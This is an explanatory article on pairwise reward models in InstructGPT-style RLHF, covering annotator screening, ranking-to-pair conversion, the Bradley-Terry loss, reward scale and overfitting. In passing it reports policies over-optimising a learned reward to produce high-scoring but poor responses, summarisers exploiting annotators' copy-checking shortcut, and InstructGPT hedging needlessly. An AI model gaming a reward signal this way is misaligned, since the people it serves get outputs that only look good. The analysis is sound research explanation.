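# Pairwise reward models in InstructGPT-style training: the winning-versus-losing loss, coarse labels and annotator agreement

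## Why a language model's reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People read responses from the model and mark which one is better. A second network learns to predict those choices and gives each response a score, and further training teaches the language model to produce responses that score well. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure, which became the pattern for ChatGPT and many later models.

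A prompt is the text a user sends, such as a question, an instruction or the opening of a story, and a response is the text the model sends back. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the actions that earned more reward become more likely. The policy is the part of the system that chooses the actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and its action is a whole response. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a cover letter has no score, so RLHF uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, its estimate of how good the response is. Annotators are the people whose choices train the reward model. The InstructGPT paper calls them "labelers".

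### Why nobody writes the reward by hand

It is hard to write a formula for a good response that a language model could be trained on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difficulty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A designer can write a simple one that roughly tracks the aim, but the robot will often end up scoring well on it without doing what the designer wanted.

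Text researchers had formulas of this rough kind for years. For summaries the usual one was ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cite several earlier criticisms that ROUGE correlates poorly with human judgement. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the central fact wrong. They also object to the other standard approach, training the model to reproduce human-written summaries word by word. This training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate the bad examples along with the good ones.

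Automatic scoring is even harder for general-purpose prompts. Automatic metrics work best for tasks like classification and question answering, but Ouyang and colleagues found that these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, which includes requests with no reference answer, such as one for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career.

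People can tell a better answer from a worse one, often even when they can't define "better" or write the better answer themselves. But reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than anyone can pay for. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy wrote two million responses during training, while the main results relied on 5,000 human choices for the simplest tasks and 60,000 for the hardest. The reward model learns from the responses that people judged and then scores the rest.

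### From simulated robots to instructions

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, training policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. Contractors watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. A network then learned a reward from these choices, so that the gap in reward between two clips predicted which one a person would pick, much as the gap between two chess ratings predicts who will win.

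With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. On some games the method matched or beat training on the real score, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect.

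Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because, in their experience, people could stay consistent far more easily when comparing clips than when giving each clip a number, above all in the robot tasks and with novel behaviours like the backflip. They report this as something they noticed during the work. Their experiment comparing the two kinds of label didn't test human consistency, because a program that knew the true reward supplied both. On the robot tasks, the network learned much better from comparisons, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict directly. On Atari, where the rewards had already been clipped to little more than their sign, results for the two kinds of label differed considerably between games, and neither was consistently better.

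Ziegler and colleagues had a similar experience with text. In early trials, people asked for an absolute number struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were "almost as useful". So the original case for comparisons is that people can make them reliably and that little is lost by using them. This is weaker than claiming that they are the best signal available, and Ouyang and colleagues say that comparisons may not be the most efficient one. Annotators could instead edit a response to improve it, or write a critique.

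In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues moved the method from game clips to language. They started with GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and had annotators choose the best of four continuations, so that each reading of a prompt covered more responses. After training on 5,000 such choices to continue passages in a given style, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. The models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked the results even more than the human-written reference summaries, but some seem to have been checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

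Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries the next year, using larger models and supervising the annotators much more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. The annotators now compared two summaries at a time. Summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) trained this way beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

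### InstructGPT's three steps

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to nearly anything a customer might type, rather than only to summaries. They hired about 40 contractors, who worked on the first two of the three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to reproduce those responses by next-word prediction, as in its original training. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, because few people had been sending instructions to a model that could not follow them. After this step, the model already answers in roughly the right form.

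The contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winning response and a losing one. To build the reward model, OpenAI copied a fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions about the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the winning response's number above the losing one's. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters throughout, even for the policy with 175 billion, because they saved a lot of computation and the largest reward models could be unstable in training.

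The last step is reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model from the first step. It writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. PPO adjusts the policy in small steps, which keeps training stable.

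If the reward model's score were the only thing that counted, the policy could drift towards strange text of a kind no annotator ever judged, where the score means very little. So OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that PPO maximises is

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose training has made some response 100 times more probable than it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so that response has to earn 4.6β more from the reward model just to break even with one whose probability has not changed. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the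 Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for including it: it keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model saw in training, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. The penalty reduces the danger without removing it, and a policy that trains too hard against a learned score can still end up with responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation.

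Reinforcement learning on its own lowered the model's results on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text into the final version of InstructGPT. The second and third steps can be repeated, with annotators comparing responses from the newest policy, but most of the comparisons used responses from models that had only been through the first step.

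### The result that spread the recipe

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They still preferred it 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompts began with text carefully chosen to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

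The annotators might have preferred InstructGPT because their own labels had trained it to match their taste, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested contractors who had labelled none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

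The method also took little computation. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. For a company that already had a large language model, this was a far better use of computation than building a bigger one.

Later in 2022, OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats InstructGPT's three steps as the foundation of later practice, though they are now only part of it. Leading developers run many more rounds of training, and they reward the model for correct answers where a program can check them, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known. They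 still use human preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### The objective, the judgement and the label

Saying that the reward model learns what people want conflates three things that can differ. The true objective is what the designers want responses to be. An annotator's considered judgement is the view he or she would reach about two responses after reading them carefully. The label is what the dataset records, and in InstructGPT's case the reward model learns only which response in a pair won.

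Careful annotators can still produce labels that don't match the designers' objective. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions are partly responsible. They had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, so annotators may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model learned that preference. If so, the annotators followed their instructions and the labels recorded their opinions correctly, but the resulting model hedged in ways the designers didn't want. Annotators also had to guess what users wanted, since they hadn't written the prompts themselves.

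The label can also fail to reflect the annotator's judgement. An annotator who checks for copied sentences because it is quicker than checking the facts may record a choice that they would take back after a second reading. Even a careful choice loses information when it is recorded, because the dataset entry is the same whether the winning response was slightly better or much better.

The 85% figure also comes from counting labels. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that testing a model with the same pool of people who trained it shows that the model fits their evaluations, not that those evaluations "capture what we really care about". OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because, it said, these were what it really cared about.

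## How InstructGPT's comparison labels were collected and simplified

OpenAI's contractors gave each response a score, answered yes/no questions about its faults, and then ranked it against the other responses to the same prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, excluding ties.

### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates for the team that labelled the training data took a four-part screening test. First, they flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses. "Sensitive" meant anything that could stir strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. Second, they ranked several responses to customers' prompts. OpenAI compared both the flags and the rankings with its researchers' own. Third, they wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts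 that called for nuance, and the researchers rated these from 1 to 7. Fourth, they said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups between them, but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

OpenAI chose labelers using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on both flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. The answers about cultural groups had no right score, so OpenAI used judgement to make the final choice.

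On two of the four parts of the screening test, a candidate did well by agreeing with OpenAI's researchers. The screening therefore favoured contractors who shared the researchers' idea of a good response. The written instructions, and the chat room where researchers answered questions about edge cases, moved the labels further towards that idea. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. A company that wants annotators to apply its standards will count this as a success. But if the labels match the designers' aims, the screening and instructions may be the reason, whatever the format of the labels.

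Nineteen contractors, roughly half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had at least an undergraduate degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% (about four people) each, followed by American at 17%. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with contractors doing the work full-time.

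### From the prompt to the ranking

Customers wrote 26,584 of the reward model's 33,207 training prompts, and the contractors wrote the other 6,623. The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. OpenAI removed personal information, filtered out prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than about 200 from any one customer. Half of the prompts had 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Over 96% of the data was in English.

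One of the paper's screenshots of the labelling interface shows a request to summarise a news article. The contractor rates the overall quality of each response, one at a time, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). Below the rating are yes/no questions, including whether the response fails to follow the instruction and whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Others cover sexual and violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, insults to a protected class, harmful advice and moral judgements. OpenAI changed these questions during the project, and also asked whether a response made up facts and whether it kept to constraints in the prompt, such as a length limit.

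The contractor reaches the ranking page only after judging every response in this way. The page has a column for each rank, from best to worst, and the contractor moves each response into a column. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses that seemed similar in quality. The responses in the screenshot are short summaries of research on parrots, one about how they mimic human speech and another about their grasp of numbers up to six.

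Contractors could skip a prompt if they couldn't tell what the user wanted, and OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. The comparisons therefore under-represent the requests that are hardest to interpret, though contractors still marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

### Why contractors ranked several responses at once

Ouyang and colleagues say they had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time to speed up the collection of comparisons. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A contractor who judged those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 responses instead of nine. The rankings in the whole training set contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI removed the ties.

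Ranking saves effort, but 36 pairs from one ranking give less information than 36 separate judgements. If an annotator misreads the worst of nine responses and ranks it first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. A ranking also can't contain a circular preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An annotator who compared those pairs on different days might well produce one, which would suggest that the three responses were hard to tell apart.

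Contractors rated every response from 1 to 7 and then ranked the responses. OpenAI later simplified this data into coarse labels, which record only which response won, when it built the training set. The simplification therefore didn't make the contractors' work easier, and the InstructGPT paper doesn't present it as a way to increase annotator agreement.

### From the ranking to the training set

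Suppose a contractor rates five summaries, A to E, as 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2, then ranks them in the same order, with B and C tied. Five summaries make ten pairs, but OpenAI dropped ties, so the reward model is trained on nine.

| Difference in rating | Pairs | What enters the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B and C | Nothing |
| 1 | A and B, A and C, D and E | A beats B, A beats C, D beats E |
| 2 | B and D, C and D | B beats D, C beats D |
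| 3 | A and D, B and E, C and E | A beats D, B beats E, C beats E |
| 4 | A and E | A beats E |

All nine entries have the same form, even though the contractor rated A and B one point apart and A and E four.

The nine pairs preserve the order of the summaries but not their ratings. Anyone with all nine could work out that A came first and E last, and could guess from the missing pair that B and C had tied. But ratings of 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4 would produce the same pairs as ratings of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, even though a middling 4 is the worst rating in the first set and the best in the second. A reward model trained on these pairs learns which summary to prefer, but the pairs contain no information about whether any of the five was good enough to send to a customer.

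The ratings and the ranking each contain information that the other lacks. When there are nine responses and only seven possible ratings, at least two responses must share a rating, but a contractor can still rank one above the other.

OpenAI used ratings and flags to evaluate finished models, but not in the reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. It used ratings from 1 to 7 to compare InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks, and flags to count how often each model made up facts or ignored an instruction. Later researchers have built losses that use graded labels, which record how strong a preference is.

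### What the pairs leave out

The size of a preference matters partly because slight preferences are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68% of the time, and the "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the study tested models only on the "much better" ones. The sample was small, and the task was unusual because it concerned how a model uses its memory of a user. But if InstructGPT's contractors were similar, some of the preferences in its training set were close to random, and they can't be identified from the labels alone.

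Dropping ties also removes evidence that two responses deserve nearly the same score, which is what a tie suggests. In the example, B and C both lose to A and both beat D and E, so their scores should end up in the same range, but no training pair compares them directly. A tie can also mean that the contractor couldn't decide, rather than that the responses were equally good. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to mark a tie when two similarly helpful responses were untruthful or harmful in different ways and it wasn't clear which would do the user more harm.

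Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many ties they dropped. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each, gives a rough idea of the possible scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, reports that ties make up 26.32% of MultiPref's annotations after very long texts were removed. The share in InstructGPT's data could be quite different, since its contractors ranked up to nine responses at once and were encouraged to give ties.

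The comparison labels also leave out the reason for each choice. Suppose D got its 3 because it made up a quotation, and E got its 2 because it ignored the request for a summary. The contractor's flags would record this difference, but the training set records only that both lost to A. The reward model has to learn from many thousands of pairs which features of a response go with winning. If accurate summaries also tend to be longer, a label recording only that A won doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of length.

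Finally, the reward model receives no information about who made the choice. OpenAI had this information and used it in one experiment to split the contractors into five groups, train reward models on the labels from four groups, and test how well they predicted the fifth group's choices. But each reward model still gives a response a single score, even when two contractors might have scored it differently.

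To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Where it measured agreement, two training annotators made the same choice about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would probably have answered differently on about one pair in four. The training set doesn't show which pairs those are, because it stores a choice that nearly everyone would make in the same way as one that would split the team in half. Ouyang and colleagues list the use of single labels among their limitations, and suggest that labelling examples several times could help to find the cases where contractors disagree and no single model is likely to suit them all. On a fixed budget, every extra judgement of an old comparison means one fewer judgement of a new one.

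### How recent datasets are collected

Some newer datasets keep much of what InstructGPT's labels left out, including how strongly annotators preferred a response and why. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset with 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 annotators. Between three and five people judge each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each writes a short justification. Annotators need a relevant degree for science prompts and experience as a software engineer for programming prompts. The scale has no zero, so an annotator cannot call a tie, but the combined score can still be zero. NVIDIA keeps the three judgements that agree most, discards the comparison if even these are more than two points apart, and rounds their average to a whole number. If two annotators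 slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to zero, and NVIDIA leaves the pair out of reward-model training. This processing removes close calls and a good deal of the disagreement.

OpenAI has tried recording the reasons for rankings separately. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four responses to prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants also rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Two people with these views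 could rank the responses in opposite orders, and the rankings alone would not show why. CoVal has 986 prompts after cleaning, far fewer than InstructGPT's training set, and was built to study disagreement.

Annotators are still asked simply to choose a winner, though sometimes the labels are collected more carefully. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports written by AI systems. They had to name a winner, without ties, and explain their choice in one to three sentences. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, so a label based on three judgements could take up to 45 minutes of paid work. In the *ResponseRank* experiments, by contrast, the researchers drew one of MultiPref's four annotations at random for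 each training pair and ignored ties, in order to "simulate typical RLHF data collection".

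## The loss that scores the winning response above the losing one

Each entry in InstructGPT's training set contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. The reward model has to learn from these entries to score any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has compared. OpenAI trained it with the pairwise loss, which is small when the winning response scores well above the losing one and large when the order is reversed.

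### From win probabilities to a loss

The loss comes from a model of contests that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so Lambert rewrites each strength as p = e^r, where r is an unrestricted score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

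P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first score rises further above the second. The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that an annotator will prefer the first response. Odds of three to one correspond to a gap of about 1.1.

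Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give conditions under which annotators' choices would follow this formula. Each response must have a single true value, which an annotator perceives with some personal error before picking the response that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which gives similar probabilities. The choice of distribution therefore matters less than the assumption that each response has one true value and annotators differ only by random error. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a rough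 approximation, useful because it gives a simple loss and "not because it captures every source of preference variation".

Maximum likelihood turns the probability model into a loss. The method looks for the parameters under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

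−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the winning response, y_l the losing one, and θ stands for the reward model's parameters. This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores. For prompts with K ranked responses, Ouyang and colleagues write the loss as

loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · E[ log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)) ]

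C(K, 2), read "K choose 2", is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. E is an average over the dataset. In effect, the loss averages over the pairs from each prompt and then over the prompts.

### How one pair moves the scores

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. If Δ is the reward gap, the derivative of a pair's loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). The quantity 1 − σ(Δ) is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong outcome, that is, to the losing response winning. In terms of the parameters, the gradient is

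−(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r_θ(x, y_w) − ∇r_θ(x, y_l)]

where ∇r_θ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise a response's score fastest. A gradient step therefore pushes the winning response's score up and the losing response's score down, with a force equal to the probability of the wrong outcome.

| Reward gap | Probability of the recorded winner | Loss | Force of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
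| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If the reward model scores the winning response 0.7 above the losing one, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.668. The remaining 0.332 is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap, which pushes the scores further apart. If the model instead scores the losing response 2 points higher, the gradient is 0.881, more than two and a half times as large. A pair already in the right order with a gap of 5 has almost no further influence.

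The push is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, and it approaches 1 as the losing response's score rises further above the winning one's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) wrongly describes it as largest for pairs with similar scores.

Once a reward model has learned the general pattern, the pairs whose labels contradict its scores have the strongest effect on training. Some of these pairs expose errors in the model, while others contain annotator mistakes, such as ranking the worst of nine responses first. The loss treats both the same way, so when the model is confident and correct, a careless label pushes it strongly in the wrong direction.

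### The zero point is free, but the scale isn't

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. InstructGPT's pairs consist of two responses to the same prompt, so the shift could also vary from prompt to prompt. The reward model could add 3 to the score of every response to a request for a poem and subtract 3 from the score of every response to a tax question, and the loss would be the same. Because no training pair compares responses to different prompts, a higher score for the poem than for the tax answer is weak evidence that the poem is better. The two scores may still be somewhat consistent because they come from the same network.

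Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a constant to the reward model's scores so that the contractors' own written responses averaged 0. This sets a reference point for the dataset as a whole, but doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. In principle, reinforcement learning doesn't need them to be comparable, because the policy only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change which ones are best.

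Doubling every score changes the loss. A gap of 0.7 becomes 1.4, and the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the first response rises from 0.668 to 0.802. If annotators choose that response 67% of the time, the larger gap fits their choices less well. The labels therefore determine the scale of the scores through how consistently annotators prefer one response. A gap of about 1 means that roughly 73% of annotators would choose the first response.

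The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, which is often related to how much better that response is but isn't the same thing, and may not be what the designers want. Suppose 95% of annotators notice a harmless typing error and prefer the response without it, while only 60% notice a dangerous mistake in some medical advice and prefer the response without that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the typing error produces a score gap of 2.94 and the medical mistake a gap of 0.41. Reinforcement learning would then reward the policy about seven times as much for removing the typing error, even if every annotator would call the medical mistake far worse once someone pointed it out.

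### Split votes and single labels

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair, and 73 of them pick the first response. The 73 labels push the gap up, each with force 1 − σ(Δ), and the 27 others push it down, each with force σ(Δ). The two sides balance when σ(Δ) = 0.73, at a gap of log(0.73/0.27), or 0.995. At that point the average loss is

−0.73 · log 0.73 − 0.27 · log 0.27 = 0.583

No other gap gives a lower loss on these labels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the loss is the cross-entropy between the labels and the predicted probability, so minimising it is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the vote. The remaining loss, 0.583, comes from the annotators' disagreement, and a larger or better network can't remove it. The loss also can't correct a wrong majority. If 73 annotators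 prefer a summary because it copies whole sentences, that summary gets the higher score.

(OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but that is a different quantity. If 73% of a large group favour one response, two people drawn from it at random agree only 61% of the time.)

Most of InstructGPT's pairs had one label, so no opposing label limits the gap between the two scores. The loss falls from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, and keeps falling without ever reaching zero. Ranking nine responses puts each one in up to eight pairs, but this doesn't limit the gaps either. All the pairs come from one consistent order, so spreading the nine scores further apart always lowers the loss.

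Sports leagues and model leaderboards rarely have this problem, because the same competitors meet repeatedly. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, every response is a new competitor and may never appear again after its first few comparisons.

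*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how minimizing this loss can fail with three possible responses. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, a reward model that fits the labels as closely as possible scores the third response infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on those scores will produce the third response, despite its true reward of 0. More data fixes this only if it includes more comparisons with the third response.

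Real reward models avoid infinite gaps partly because they compute scores from features that similar texts share, instead of storing a separate score for each response. Suppose the training set has 100 different pairs, each with a detailed summary, a brief one and a single label, and the detailed summary wins 73 times. If the only thing the network represents about these pairs is which summary is more detailed, it has to give them all the same gap, and the best gap is again 0.995. The labels then work like votes on the same question. Sun and colleagues trace this use of features to a 1973 statistics paper, and prove that a neural network trained this way recovers the true reward gaps as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features and that few pairs are so lopsided that one response nearly always wins.

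A large network can also tell the 100 pairs apart by their wording. If it is trained on them enough times, it can fit all 100 labels, including the 27 that go against the trend, and its predictions for new pairs get worse. The usual protection against this overfitting is to stop training early. Zhu and colleagues calculate that if all scores start out equal, then after a single gradient step each response's score is proportional to its number of wins minus its number of losses. In the example with three responses, the first wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its one comparison with the third, for a net count of about 461. The third response has a net count of 1. The first is still far ahead, as it should be, because one comparison has only a limited effect on a score.

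But early stopping also introduces errors. The second response in that example has a net count of about −462, far below the third response's 1, although both have a true reward of 0. After one step, the scores depend on how often a response appears in the dataset as well as how often it wins. Stopping early prevents rare responses from getting extreme scores, but the gaps between scores may still be far from the true ones.

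Zhu and colleagues also saw overfitting with neural networks. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to relabel a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With the ordinary pairwise loss, these smaller models began to overfit after one or two passes through the training data (epochs).

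### Narrow wins and clear wins

A coarse label doesn't record how clear the win was, so the loss pushes up the reward gap equally for a narrow win and a clear one if both start with the same gap. The reward model can still end up with different gaps for them, but the difference has to come from something other than the individual labels.

Inconsistent labels across similar pairs may be one source of information about how much better the winning response is. If annotators often reverse their preference when the difference in quality is small, the labels for close pairs will partly cancel out, while those for lopsided pairs won't. This works only if the training set has enough similar pairs and small differences lead to more reversals. A slight advantage that every annotator notices, such as the absence of a typo, produces the same labels as a large one.

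How far a response's score moves also depends on its place in the ranking. A contractor rated the five summaries A to E 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2. If all five start with equal scores from the reward model, the first gradient step moves each score in proportion to the summary's wins minus its losses. A has four wins and no losses, so its score rises by 4 units. B and C each have two wins and one loss, so theirs rise by 1. D's score falls by 2 and E's by 4. A is then 3 units above B and 8 above E, although the labels did not include how far apart any two summaries were.

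These distances come from counting the summaries in between. If the contractor had ranked only A and E, the distance between them would be 2 units instead of 8, since A would have one win and E one loss. So a ranking gives the loss function some information about distance, but that information depends on which other responses were ranked. Later loss functions include the recorded strength of the preference directly, as a margin or a soft label.

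### Training InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI replaced GPT-3's last layer, the unembedding layer, with a single-output layer, which engineers often call a scalar head. They usually read its output at the last token of the response and ignore the outputs at earlier tokens, because the network processes text from left to right and only its final state takes in the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this as the standard recipe, together with the pairwise loss.

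In their main text, Ouyang and colleagues say the reward model started from the supervised fine-tuned model. But in the appendix, they say the final version started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense. They used this model mostly for historical reasons, and the other starting points gave similar results.

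Reward models with 175 billion parameters could sometimes reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their instability and the compute they needed in PPO outweighed this advantage. PPO needs a value function, a network that predicts the reward a response is heading for, so that training can compare the result with the prediction. OpenAI started the value function from a copy of the reward model, so an unstable reward model made a poor starting point, and a larger one meant PPO would have to run two networks of that size. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates (the size of each gradient step) and produced policies just as good as those from the larger models.

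OpenAI trained the reward model for one epoch, updating its parameters after each batch of 64 prompts. A prompt with nine responses gives up to 36 pairs, so a batch could hold up to 2,304. The training set had 33,207 prompts, which makes about 519 updates. The learning rate started at 0.000009 and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Changing the rate by as much as 50% made little difference, but when trained for more than one epoch, the model quickly overfitted and its loss on held-out comparisons rose. Lambert still describes a single epoch as the most common practice.

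### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

When OpenAI split the rankings into pairs, shuffled all the pairs and trained the reward model on them, the model overfitted within a single epoch.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling spreads those pairs across different batches, so the same response contributes to as many as eight separate updates. One pass through the pairs is then more like eight passes through the responses, which leads to overfitting. After the first update, the network can lower its loss on the remaining pairs by memorising that the response tends to win, without learning anything about why. The pairs also share an annotator, so a single misreading can affect several updates.

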